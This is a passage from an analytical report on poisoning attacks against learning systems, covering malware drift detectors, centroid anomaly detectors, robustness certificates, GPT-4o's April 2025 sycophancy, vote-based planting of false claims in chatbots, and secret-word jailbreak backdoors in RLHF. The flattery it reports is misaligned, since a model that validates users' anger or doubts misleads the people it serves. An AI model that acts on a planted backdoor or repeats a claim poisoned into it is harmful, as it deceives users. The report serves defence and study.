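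The operator could detect the increase by comparing current traffic with the average from six months earlier. But a growing company could produce the same increase, so the operator would again need outside evidence, such as the number of customers. A slow attack gives the operator more time to collect this evidence. The attacker also has to supply the extra traffic for months, which costs more than a single flood and gives people more chances to notice where it comes from.

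### Attacks on drift detectors for malware

Outside evidence also has to be relevant to the right question. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied a system in which human analysts check the labels but may still miss the attack (*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*).

The system combines a malware classifier with a drift detector that ranks new programs by how unusual they are. Analysts inspect the 500 most unusual programs and block any malware they find. The most unusual programs also go into the training data for the next version of both models. This helps the system keep up with new software, but it also makes programs that look like drift more likely to enter the training data.

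The attacker adds a pattern of features, called a trigger, to harmless programs. Analysts correctly label these programs as harmless. A classifier trained on them learns to associate the trigger with harmless software, and the attacker can then add the same trigger to malware. This is targeted poisoning, since the classifier should still work normally on programs without the trigger.

Yang and colleagues tested the attack on Windows programs and Android apps. They assumed that the attacker knew 10% of the training programs and built the trigger on substitute models trained on that 10%. Against the classifier alone, the attack succeeded for 87% to 100% of Windows malware with 100 planted programs, about 0.3% of the training data. With 500 planted Android apps, it succeeded over 99% of the time.

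To succeed against the whole system, malware with the trigger must also stay out of the 500 programs the analysts inspect. Planting more programs sometimes made this harder. One of the two drift detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each program into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. CADE treats a program as unusual if its compressed form is far from both the centre of the harmless programs and the centre of the malicious ones.

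Yang and colleagues attributed the result to the limited space near the centre of the harmless group. To reconstruct many planted programs accurately, the autoencoder has to keep them apart, so it moves programs with the trigger further out. Malware with the trigger then looks more unusual and is more likely to reach an analyst.

Their measurements support this explanation only in some settings. In one test on Windows programs with a small autoencoder, the average distance of triggered malware from the harmless centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of planted programs increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance fell from 0.63 to 0.59. An operator therefore cannot count on a bigger attack being easier to detect.

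The experiments also simplified retraining by adding only the attacker's programs to the original training data, whereas a real system would add many genuine new programs as well. The study therefore doesn't show how the attack would work during natural drift.

The second drift detector, Transcendent, compares a program with the training examples of each class. One version makes this comparison using the classifier's own internal representation of the program. Yang and colleagues tested this version on Windows malware with the added features, without first poisoning the training data. Far more of the malware got past both models than when Transcendent used a separate autoencoder. Changes that make malware look harmless to the classifier also affect a detector that relies on the same representation, so the detector is a less independent check.

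## What can be proved about an attacker who adapts

In most of the experiments so far, the attackers planned their false data in advance. An *adaptive attacker* watches the model change and chooses each planted item after seeing the latest update. Such an attacker may find a better attack than any that researchers thought to test. A proof can cover every attack within stated limits, such as a maximum share of the data that the attacker can plant, but most proofs so far apply to simple models.

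### Dragging an average

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like. It represents each request as a list of numbers and keeps the average, or *centroid*, of n normal requests. It accepts and learns from any new request within a distance r of the centroid, and raises an alarm for any other.

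The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies outside this radius. Kloft and Laskov assumed that the attacker always knows the detector's exact state, since a defence should not depend on secrecy. The attacker can send new requests but cannot change anyone else's.

The attacker's best strategy is to send a request at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the malicious request, wait for the centre to move, and repeat. This is slow poisoning done as fast as possible without triggering an alarm.

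How well it works depends on the update rule. Suppose the detector moves its centre c by a fixed fraction of the distance to each accepted request x:

c ← c + (x − c)/n

This is the earlier update for a mean with a step size of 1/n. A planted request lies r away from the centre, so it moves the centre by r/n. After i planted requests, the centre has moved by

D = i/n

where D is measured in radii. With n = 1,000, an attacker needs 5,000 requests to move the centre by five radii.

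If the detector instead averages everything it has ever accepted, its step size shrinks as the data accumulate. Starting from n honest requests, the attacker's i requests move the centre by

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker now needs at least n(e^D − 1) requests, or about 147,000 for the same five radii. But the shrinking step also reduces the influence of honest requests, so the detector can no longer track natural drift.

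A detector with a fixed window of n requests can also choose which old request to drop. Dropping the oldest or a random one gives the attacker the same steady progress on average. Dropping the one most similar to the new request keeps the remaining data varied, but in simulations with a window of 100, the centre still moved at a steady rate. When the data had many dimensions, it moved faster than under the simple rule above.

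Kloft and Laskov also tried the similarity rule on recorded web traffic with 20 kinds of real exploit. The window held 250 requests, and the attacker never needed to replace more than 35% of that number.

### Capping the attacker's share

These attackers controlled all the incoming data. Suppose instead that they supply only a share ν of it, while the honest requests average out at the original centre. Once the centre has moved by D radii, a planted request pushes it another 1/n of a radius away, and an honest one pulls it back by D/n on average. The two forces balance when

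ν/n = (1 − ν)D/n

and therefore

D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker with a share ν = 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. With 20%, the limit is 0.25 radii. The window length n doesn't change the limit, only the speed of the attack. With n = 1,000 and ν = 5%, the centre moves nine tenths of the way to its limit in about 2,400 requests.

This calculation assumes that the detector accepts all honest requests. In practice, moving the centre leaves some of them outside the radius, where they can no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a limit α on the share of honest requests that the detector rejects. If the share exceeds α, the operator restores a safe earlier version and pauses learning, which is a form of rollback. The average displacement then stays below

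(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058 radii, only slightly more than before.

The formula predicted the simulated attacks well. For one exploit against a Microsoft web server, it predicted that the attacker would need 15.2% of the traffic. The attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. Across the 20 kinds of exploit, the required share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. These shares are low because the malicious requests were already close to the accepted region, at most 0.18 radii outside it. Capping the attacker's share at 5% would have stopped all the attacks, but capping it at 10% would not.

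The limit also assumes that honest traffic does not drift. Suppose its average moves by δ radii per request, and the attacker tries to hold the detector back. Adding the drift to the balance above gives a gap of

(ν + δn)/(1 − ν)

With ν = 5% and δ = 0.0001, the gap is 0.16 radii for n = 1,000 but only 0.063 for n = 100. So when the data drifts, a small step lets the attacker keep the model further out of date.

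### What clipping can guarantee

The accepted radius limits how far one planted request can move the centre, much as clipping limits the influence of one error. The same balance therefore applies to the clipped estimate from the start of this report. With a cap of c and a planted share ε, its bias settles at

εc/(1 − ε)

if the noise in honest feedback is small. For ε = 5% and c = 3, this gives the earlier figure of 0.16. The planted values in that example were fixed, but they already pushed as hard as the cap allows, so an adaptive attacker can do no better in the long run.

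Adaptation matters once the attacker controls more than half the feedback. A fixed planted value can move the estimate no further than that value. If the attacker instead keeps planting values 3 units above the current estimate, the honest feedback is too weak to stop the estimate from rising without limit.

If the attacker can plant only K items in total, a stronger guarantee is possible. Each planted item widens the gap between the estimate and the true mean by at most ηc. Each honest item narrows the gap by η times its current size, as long as the gap is no larger than c. The total narrowing cannot exceed the total widening, so

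η × (sum of the gaps at honest items) ≤ K × ηc

The step size η cancels, and the gaps caused by K planted items add up to at most Kc, or an average of at most Kc/T over T honest items. With c = 3, 100 planted items among 10,000 honest ones cause an average gap of at most 0.03, and 1,000 among a million cause at most 0.003. This limit approaches zero if the number of planted items grows more slowly than the stream. If planted items stay at 5% of the stream, the limit stays at 0.16 however much data arrives.

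This guarantee fails if a burst pushes the gap above c, which takes more than 1/η planted items in a row. At η = 0.01, a burst of 1,000 can move the estimate by 30 units. Each honest item can then pull it back by only 0.03, and the gaps add up to about 15,000 instead of 3,000. A model that clips its feedback still needs protection against long bursts, such as a limit on each user's share of the feedback in any hour.

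No other method can remove the error caused by a constant share of planted data. Suppose honest values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of the stream is planted. An attacker can then make the data look exactly the same under two true means that differ by 0.13, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.066 for one of them. The clipped estimate's limit of 0.16 is about two and a half times this minimum.

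Proofs about ordinary noise do not cover an attacker who adapts. *Heavy-tailed Streaming Statistical Estimation* (2021) gives guarantees for clipped gradient descent under *heavy-tailed* noise, in which extreme values are rare but more common than in a normal distribution. The guarantees cover estimating a mean, linear regression and a wider class of optimisation problems. They assume that the extreme values come from the same random process as the rest of the data. The paper leaves to future work the case where a constant share of the data are arbitrary outliers.

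### When changing labels has a price

A cap is one way to limit an attacker. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, instead gave the attacker a cost for every change. In their model, a "teacher" supplies the correct labels and a "student" learns from them, but an attacker can alter the labels on the way. If y is the correct label and y* is the one the attacker wants the student to learn, the student receives

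(1 − a)y + ay*

The attacker chooses a value *a* for each batch, where 0 leaves the labels alone and 1 replaces them completely. A parameter *C* sets the penalty for changing the labels, so 1/*C* measures the strength of the attack.

The long-run damage is easy to find for a linear model that learns from large batches. If a stays constant, the student eventually learns the altered labels and ends up a fraction a of the way from the correct model to the attacker's. The attacker pays for the remaining distance and for the changes, which in suitable units add up to

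½(1 − a)² + ½Ca²

This total is smallest at a = 1/(C + 1). With C = 4, the student ends up a fifth of the way to the attacker's model, and with C = 1 it ends up halfway.

Accuracy can fall much more suddenly than this smooth formula suggests. Suppose the task is to choose between two classes and the attacker wants every answer reversed. Until the halfway point, C = 1, the student's scores shrink but keep the right sign, so its answers stay correct. Past that point, all the signs flip and accuracy drops from 100% to 0%. An operator who monitors only accuracy would see nothing wrong just before the drop, but one who also monitors the scores could see them shrinking.

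To a first approximation, the step size η affects only how fast the damage happens, as with the lasting attack on the estimate of a mean. With D inputs, the student closes about η/D of the remaining gap at each step. In the simulations, this was 2% a step, so the student closed 90% of the initial gap in about 115 steps.

Batch size does matter. Margiotta and colleagues analysed a *greedy* attacker, who sees the current model and batch but plans only one update ahead. With batches of P items, the student ends up at a distance of

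1 / (CP/(P + 2) + 1)

With C = 1, this distance is 0.75 for single items, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. The attacker also changes the labels less in small batches: a averages 0.25 for single items and 0.5 for large batches. With single items, the attacker can save the bigger changes for the inputs that will move the student most. If the attacker can choose a different change for each label, the distance is 0.75 at any batch size, so larger batches no longer help.

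Clean data from a source that the attacker cannot reach helps more. If the attacker can alter only a share ρ of each large batch, the distance falls to 1/(C/ρ + 1). At C = 1 and ρ = 10%, that is 0.09 instead of 0.5. But clean data gives little protection when large changes carry little penalty for the attacker. At C = 0.01, the student still moves 0.91 of the way to the attacker's model, because the attacker shifts the few labels it controls by nine times the distance to the target. If a label check kept a at 1 or below, the distance could not exceed about 0.1. The operator therefore has to limit both the attacker's share of the data and the size of each change.

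In the simulations, greedy attacks did almost as well as attacks planned with full knowledge of the future data. Margiotta and colleagues also attacked image classifiers, including two networks in which only the last layer kept learning, and accuracy again collapsed once the attack passed a critical strength. The analysis included no natural drift and no defences.

### A certificate for every adaptive attack

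*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate an upper limit, called a *certificate*, on the damage from any adaptive attack. The attacker knows the learning rule and the honest data, and sees every past version of the model. Each new item comes from the attacker with probability ε and from the honest data otherwise. The attacker can choose any item from an allowed set, such as all values within a range.

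Checking every possible sequence of planted items would be impossible. The certificate replaces this task with a search over a single step. Let θ be the current parameters, θ′ the parameters after the next update, z the attacker's item and ℓ(θ) the loss that the attacker wants to increase. For any function λ that gives each set of parameters a score, the long-run average loss is at most

the maximum over θ and z of [ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)]

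where E is the average over honest and planted items.

If the parameters stay within a bounded range, their score λ can't rise or fall without limit, so its changes average out to zero over a long run. Adding these changes to the loss therefore doesn't alter the long-run average, which means the average loss can't exceed the maximum of the loss plus the change in λ. Every choice of λ gives a valid limit, but some limits are much tighter than others. Bose and colleagues searched for a quadratic λ that gives a tight one.

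The estimate of a mean shows how this works. Suppose the true mean is 0, honest values have variance 1, and 5% of the values come from an attacker who must stay between −3 and 3. The loss is the squared error θ², and the step size is 0.1. Take λ(θ) = 6.6θ². The attacker's worst choice is 3 when θ is positive and −3 when it is negative, and the expression in brackets becomes approximately

−0.25θ² + 0.18|θ| + 0.092

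The certified bound on the average squared error never exceeds 0.124, so no adaptive attack can raise the error above that value. The table compares this bound with two particular attacks.

| Step size | No attack | Always plants 3 | Always pushes away from the true mean | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.095 | about 0.11 | 0.124 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.029 | about 0.030 | 0.035 |

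At the larger step size, the adaptive attacker does more damage than one who always plants the same value, because random noise moves the estimate to both sides of the true mean and the adaptive attacker can push it further in either direction. The smaller step averages out more of the noise, but even a tiny step cannot bring the limit below 0.0225, the square of the average planted push (0.05 × 3).

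The smaller step looks safer here only because the certificate assumes that the distribution of honest data stays the same. An operator who relied on the certificate alone would choose a step size too small for a distribution that changes.

### Tests of the certificate

Bose and colleagues used the certificate to choose a learner's settings. They added the loss without an attack to a multiple of the certified limit and looked for settings that made the total small.

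The first experiment was to estimate the mean of 20-dimensional data. The defence added random noise to every update, and the noise's strength and shape were tuned on ten simulated datasets. On 50 new ones, the reported error was much lower with the defence than without it. This result is hard to explain because the noise averages zero, so in a linear update it can only increase the worst squared error that an all-knowing attacker can cause. The value given by the published formula for the certificate also rises with the amount of noise.

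The tests on linear classifiers have a clearer rationale. These models used *regularisation*, which shrinks the weights a little at every update. Let s be the strength of the regularisation. If each item is scaled to a length of at most 1, a planted item can add at most η to the length of the weights, and each update removes a fraction sη of that length. The attacker's direct contribution to the weights therefore settles at no more than

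ε/s

The step size cancels again. With 5% of items planted, this limit is 0.83 at s = 0.06, the strongest setting Bose and colleagues tried, and 17 at s = 0.003, the weakest. For comparison, the classifier can't answer any item with full confidence unless its weights have a length of at least 1. Strong regularisation also shrinks what the model learns from honest data, so the operator has to trade normal accuracy for protection.

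Bose and colleagues tested classifiers on three image datasets against three attacks, with 1% to 5% of the items planted. One attack flipped the labels of existing items, and the other two used the model's gradients to design harmful items. The loss under these attacks always stayed below the certified limit. The loss under the worst possible attack must lie between the highest loss from these three attacks and the certified limit.

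The researchers also chose the settings using different tasks from the one they tested. For example, they used four pairs of handwritten digits, such as 4 and 9, to choose settings for telling 1 from 7. This resembles real deployment, where the operator must choose settings before seeing the data. But a certificate calculated on old tasks does not strictly guarantee anything about a new task.

### The reward model

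The last test used a *reward model*, which scores answers so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. Reward models often learn from users' ratings, which an attacker can falsify. Bose and colleagues trained theirs on HelpSteer, a public dataset of answers rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities.

They passed each prompt and answer through BERT, an early language model, and kept the 30 directions in which its output varied most. They did not update BERT. The reward model was a linear formula with 31 weights, one for each direction and one for a constant. They searched over settings similar to those in the image tests and tested helpfulness and correctness separately.

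In both tests, models whose settings gave them high certified limits did worse under the simulated attacks than models with low limits. This suggests that an operator can use the certificate to compare settings before training on untrusted ratings.

The model also used the ratings more simply than a normal reward model does. In effect, it learned to separate good answers from bad ones, but not how good each one was. The researchers converted the ratings from a 0–4 scale to a scale from −1 to 1, then multiplied each answer's features by its rating. A middle rating of 2 became 0, so the model learned nothing from that answer. A rating of 3 became 0.5, and the training rule then pushed the answer's score up to 2, while a perfect 4 required a score of only 1.

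Bose and colleagues tested only linear models and left deep networks to future work. ServiceNow's article about the research, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, goes beyond those tests by presenting the framework as a way to protect reward models in reinforcement learning. It mentions ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as examples of systems that learn from new feedback.

The certificate would be hard to extend to a large network. A quadratic λ for 31 weights has about 500 coefficients, but one for a billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁷. The calculation also has to find the worst case over all possible parameters, which is much harder when the update is not a simple function of them. An operator could certify a linear last layer on top of a fixed network, as in the HelpSteer test, but the certificate would stop holding if the rest of the network were updated too.

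Even for a linear model, the certificate covers only the loss the operator chose to measure. In the image tests, this was the average loss on honest data, which targeted poisoning barely affects. The method allows a separate certificate for a rare topic, but the operator has to know which topic to protect.

The certificate also limits only the average damage over a long run, so it permits short periods in which the model does much worse. It assumes that each item has the same chance of coming from the attacker, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can choose when to act. Someone who supplies 5% of a month's ratings but can send them all in one day might account for most of that day's ratings, and a certificate calculated for 5% would not apply.

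## Ratings from chat users

Many chat products let people rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can use these ratings to train the next version of the model. A rating records whether the user liked an answer, which is different from whether the answer was true or good for them. In April 2025 this difference led OpenAI to release an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and withdraw it within days.

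### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o by retraining it periodically. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates since the model's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one model. It first fine-tuned the model on good answers written by people or other models, then used reinforcement learning with a reward that combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, safe and liked by users.

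The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, or excessive flattery and agreement.

Changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose a frank answer earns 0.2 points more total reward than a flattering one, and each of two changes reduces that lead by 0.15. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.05, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

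Before release, OpenAI tested the combined model offline on skills such as maths and coding, ran safety tests, and had its own experts try the model by hand. It then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on similar groups. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some experts said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good trial results, a decision it later called wrong.

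OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough of this behaviour to change the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

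### A trial that rewarded the fault

OpenAI's release process was a validation gate, but none of its offline tests measured flattery. The user trial could not make up for this, because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that flatters people may do well on all three. Training on ratings had already helped to make the model more flattering, so the trial was not independent evidence that the update was good. A larger trial would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

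Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting human evaluators' quirks to look better without giving better answers. A study in *Science* led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reports that people nevertheless trusted and preferred the sycophantic answers. A trial that scores models by user approval could therefore favour one that leaves users worse off.

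A trusted set for flattery could resemble part of the same study's test material, 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other readers had decided that they had. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. A developer could compare this share between the old and new versions of a model. The verdicts come from strangers, so they don't depend on whether the person asking liked the answer, although Reddit readers can also be wrong.

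The GPT-4o ratings were sincere, and OpenAI reported no attack. A thumbs-up for a flattering answer correctly records that the user liked it. OpenAI's mistake was to give these ratings too much weight as evidence of quality. Clipping each user's influence would have helped little, because many users preferred agreeable answers.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates before release. In its first post, the company had said it would change how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily, but it did not say it would stop training on ratings.

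OpenAI says it has since fixed the problem. In a small informal test, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* found that ChatGPT usually pushed back, but the opening of its answer still shifted slightly towards the user's opinion. Other developers have continued to train on users' reactions, as Cursor did with Composer in 2026.

### Using votes to plant a falsehood

Users can also deliberately teach a model something false through their ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker with no more access than any other user. The attacker can write prompts and vote on the answers, but cannot write the answers or edit the training data directly. Because a model may answer the same prompt in different ways, the attacker can get it to produce a false claim some of the time and vote for that claim whenever it appears. When the developer later trains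 on the votes, the model may repeat the claim to people who ask an ordinary question.

Hillel and colleagues simulated this with two open 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr-7B-beta and Qwen 2.5-7B, and reported their main results for Zephyr. The attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 rated answers in the training set, and the rest came from a public collection that stood in for ordinary feedback. Most of the experiments used KTO, a training method that makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely, while limiting how far the model moves from its earlier version.

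The researchers first asked the model questions that offered one true and one false answer. On questions about invented creatures, the model chose the false answer 5% of the time before the attack and 51% to 65% of the time after it, depending on the version of the attack. On questions about false financial news, it chose the false answer 34% of the time before the attack and 81% after.

The attack was much less effective on open questions, which are what most people ask a chatbot. It had almost no effect on open answers about the creatures or the news, even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were planted. With 5,000 of 10,000 planted, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. When the researchers wrote the false training examples themselves, the claim appeared in 93% of open answers after only 200 examples. Relying on the model's own answers therefore made the attack much weaker.

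Computer code was the exception. After training on 200 planted ratings, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggested that ratings can more easily reinforce something a model can already do than teach it a new fact. Insecure code is common in training text, so the ratings only had to make the model produce it more often.

The researchers repeated the test on invented creatures using *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. They called the result comparable to KTO's, but their figures were much lower, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open ones.

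Honest ratings on other subjects did not cancel the planted ones. With 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the planted ratings all pushing the model in one direction on one subject, which ordinary ratings rarely concern. As with the rare code suggestion, the attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the feedback on that topic.

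In the paper, a single user carries out the attack, but one person casting 200 votes for the same claim should be easy to notice. If the developer counted at most ten votes from each account, the attacker would need 20 accounts. The study covers small models and simulated feedback, and commercial products may have protections that the researchers could not test.

### Why a test of average quality can miss it

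The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge test, hardly fell in any of these attacks. In the experiment where the researchers wrote the false examples themselves, it went from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who compared only these scores would have approved the poisoned model.

An attack on a rare topic barely changes average accuracy. Suppose one question in 10,000 concerns the attacker's topic, and the attack raises the share of wrong answers on it from 5% to 65%. Average accuracy then falls by 0.006 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 random questions, with accuracy around 60%, chance alone moves the score by about 1.5 points, and there is a 90% probability that the test contains no question on the topic.

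A user trial has the same difficulty, because few participants will ask about the topic and those who do may not recognise the answer as false. GPT-4o's flattery could have appeared in any conversation, so one suitable test might have revealed it. To find a planted claim, however, the developer has to know roughly which topics to test.

Developers can look for signs of an attack by counting ratings by topic. In the main experiment, one rating in ten was part of the attack, so a count would have shown an unusual cluster. The developer could then write new questions on that topic, take the answers from outside sources, and test the updated model on them before release. Counting would work less well in a product with millions of ratings, where a few hundred on one subject would look normal.

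### How many false ratings an attack needs

The first detailed estimates came from a different attack, carried out by someone hired to rate answers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a dishonest rater who adds a secret word to some prompts and prefers the more harmful of two answers whenever the word is present. The rater wants to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour triggered by the secret word, so that the model complies with harmful requests containing the word but still refuses all others.

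The experiments first trained a reward model on the ratings, then used its scores to train the chat model. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a public set of about 42,500 rated conversations from Anthropic.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller version preferred the safer of two answers 73% of the time. After the researchers altered 0.5% of the ratings (212 conversations), it did so 43% of the time when the secret word was present and about 74% of the time when it was absent. An ordinary accuracy test therefore didn't detect the corruption, and a certificate on the average loss, like the one from Bose and colleagues, would offer little protection.

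Corrupting the chat model took about ten times as many false ratings as corrupting the reward model. The backdoor appeared when 5% of the ratings, or about 2,100 conversations, were false. The attack probably needs more false ratings because the attacker judges answers only while the reward model is learning. In the second stage, the chat model writes new answers, and the attacker has to rely on the reward model to score them wrongly. It was enough for 3% of the ratings to be false when the attack targeted a single harmful topic, or when the chat model trained on the prompts twice. The larger model was no harder to attack than the smaller one.

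Rando and Tramèr thought that 5% might be impractical for an attacker. But their experiments put the altered conversations in both the ratings and the fine-tuning that came before the reward model. They wrote that the attack also works when the fine-tuning data are clean, so they did not think this mattered.

Newer experiments suggest that it can matter a lot. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned each stage separately and then both together, using one Llama 3 model and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their fine-tuning data contained 4,500 refusal examples, some of which they changed into harmful answers to prompts with a secret phrase.

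Altering 2% of the refusals, about 90 examples, gave the fine-tuned model a backdoor that made it comply with over 90% of harmful requests containing the phrase. Later training on clean ratings reduced this compliance almost to zero. In tests on the smallest model, false ratings alone also had little effect when they made up 5% of the reward model's data. But when the researchers combined the altered refusals with these false ratings, the backdoor returned, because clean training had suppressed it without removing it.

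| Training on ratings | False ratings alone | With poisoned fine-tuning data as well |
|---|---|---|
| Through a reward model | Little effect at 5% | Backdoor works at 5% |
| Directly, with DPO | Complete success at 2% | Nearly complete success at 1% |

DPO was easier to poison because the ratings change the chat model directly instead of through a reward model, much as they did in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues. In the DPO row of the table, the poisoned fine-tuning data was only 0.5% of the refusals, or about 23 examples.

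These results make it hard to set a single limit below which false ratings are safe. The share an attacker needs depends on the training method, the attacker's goal and what the model has already learned from other sources. A developer who checks the ratings but not the earlier data may conclude that a 5% attack is harmless when it is not. Testing the finished model could catch the backdoor only if the test included the secret phrase, which the developer would not know.

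*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds false preferences to a fixed dataset may need a large number of them. However, most of the methods the paper lists for training on a fixed set of ratings assume random mistakes rather than an attack.

### Judging the user as well as the rating

A single false rating is hard to recognise, but somebody who gives one may give many. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) studied how to use this while the company was running BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot open to the American public. Their paper, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, compared methods that judge each item separately with methods that also consider who sent it.

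Their test task was to learn which messages are offensive from about 200 messages that users had labelled as safe or unsafe. Each simulated user supplied about ten. Half of the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were "trolls". The defence works as follows:

1. Split the labelled messages into several parts. For each part, train a model on all the others and use it to predict the labels.
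2. Count how often the predictions disagree with each user's labels.
3. Discard all the data from users with too many disagreements.
4. From the remaining users, discard only the individual items on which the model disagrees.

Counting each user's disagreements with the model can remove more bad data and less honest data than judging each item alone. Suppose the model disagrees with 20% of a helper's labels and 60% of a troll's. Discarding every item with a disagreement would remove 20% of the honest data and leave 40% of the trolls' data. Discarding every user with at least five disagreements in ten items would remove 83% of trolls and only 3% of helpers.

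The table shows the final model's error rate for two kinds of troll. One gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The other, a "gaslight troll", sent only offensive messages that were hard to recognise and marked them all as safe.

| Data removed before training | Trolls who usually flip labels | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious items | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
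| Suspicious users, then suspicious items | 12% | 28% |
| All troll data, found with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, removing whole users did worse than removing individual items because it also discarded those users' correct labels. Combining the two methods came fairly close to the ideal result. Against gaslight trolls, every filter in the table made the model worse than using no filter. Ju and colleagues suspected that this was because the training data lacked correctly labelled examples of the kind of messages these trolls mislabelled. If a model has seen such messages only with the label "safe", nothing in its training data contradicts that label.

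An attacker who plants a false claim on an obscure topic supplies all the ratings of answers about it. Part of the problem is that the defence splits the data by item, so some of the attacker's ratings train the model, and its predictions then match the rest. Keeping all of a user's ratings in the same part would prevent this when the attacker uses only one account.

A group of accounts could still make one another's ratings look correct. If 20 accounts each submit ten ratings that support the same claim, the model that checks one account has already learned the claim from the other 19. New accounts are also hard to judge because they have little history. With only two ratings per user, a rule that requires both to look wrong would remove just 36% of the trolls in the earlier example. With one rating per user, judging the user is the same as judging the item. Ju and colleagues tested neither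 coordinated groups nor new accounts.

### What filtering did for BlenderBot

Ju and colleagues also tested their approach on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, and considering the user again improved the detection of bad messages. This test covered only what people wrote to the chatbot, not whether their ratings were honest. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) applied user filtering to real ratings when they trained the chatbot's successor, BlenderBot 3x.

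The ratings were noisy even without an attack. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes an early sample in which paid annotators disagreed with 30% of users' likes and 21% of their dislikes. In the larger sample that Xu and colleagues used, annotators approved of 90% of the answers users had liked and 83% of those nobody had rated, so a like added only a little information. The annotators also approved of more than half of the answers users had marked as nonsensical.

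Users rated only about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages, so someone who rated every message would have as much influence as about 22 ordinary users with the same number of messages. This is another reason to cap the number of ratings counted from each account.

About 30% of the participants tried to provoke the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. Their ratings were only slightly less reliable than other people's, and Xu and colleagues concluded that much of this feedback was sincere. A developer who excluded these participants would lose useful ratings and could still miss attackers who write politely.

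To measure the effect of filtering, Xu and colleagues trained several versions of a reward model and tested them on a trusted set of answers on which three paid annotators all agreed.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 user ratings | 80.7% |
| User ratings after removing unreliable users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 labels from paid annotators | 88.8% |
| Paid labels and filtered user ratings together | 89.2% |

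Filtering removed only a small part of the error. The paid labels worked much better, though there were only a quarter as many. Adding the filtered ratings to them gained less than half a point. Some of the paid labels' advantage may come from their similarity to the test, since annotators produced both.

The reward model still made the users' conversations useful for training. In tests on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter chatbot, training directly on the thumbs ratings raised the share of good answers from 83.3% to 85.1%. The share rose to 90.4% with training on all the chatbot's past answers, labelled by a reward model that combined paid labels, user ratings and safety data. But the same reward model also scored the results, so a chatbot that learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes would have looked better than it was. Xu and colleagues therefore asked people to judge the answers of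 the full-sized BlenderBot 3x. The judges rated 94.4% of its answers as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

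## A shopping agent trained each night on user reactions

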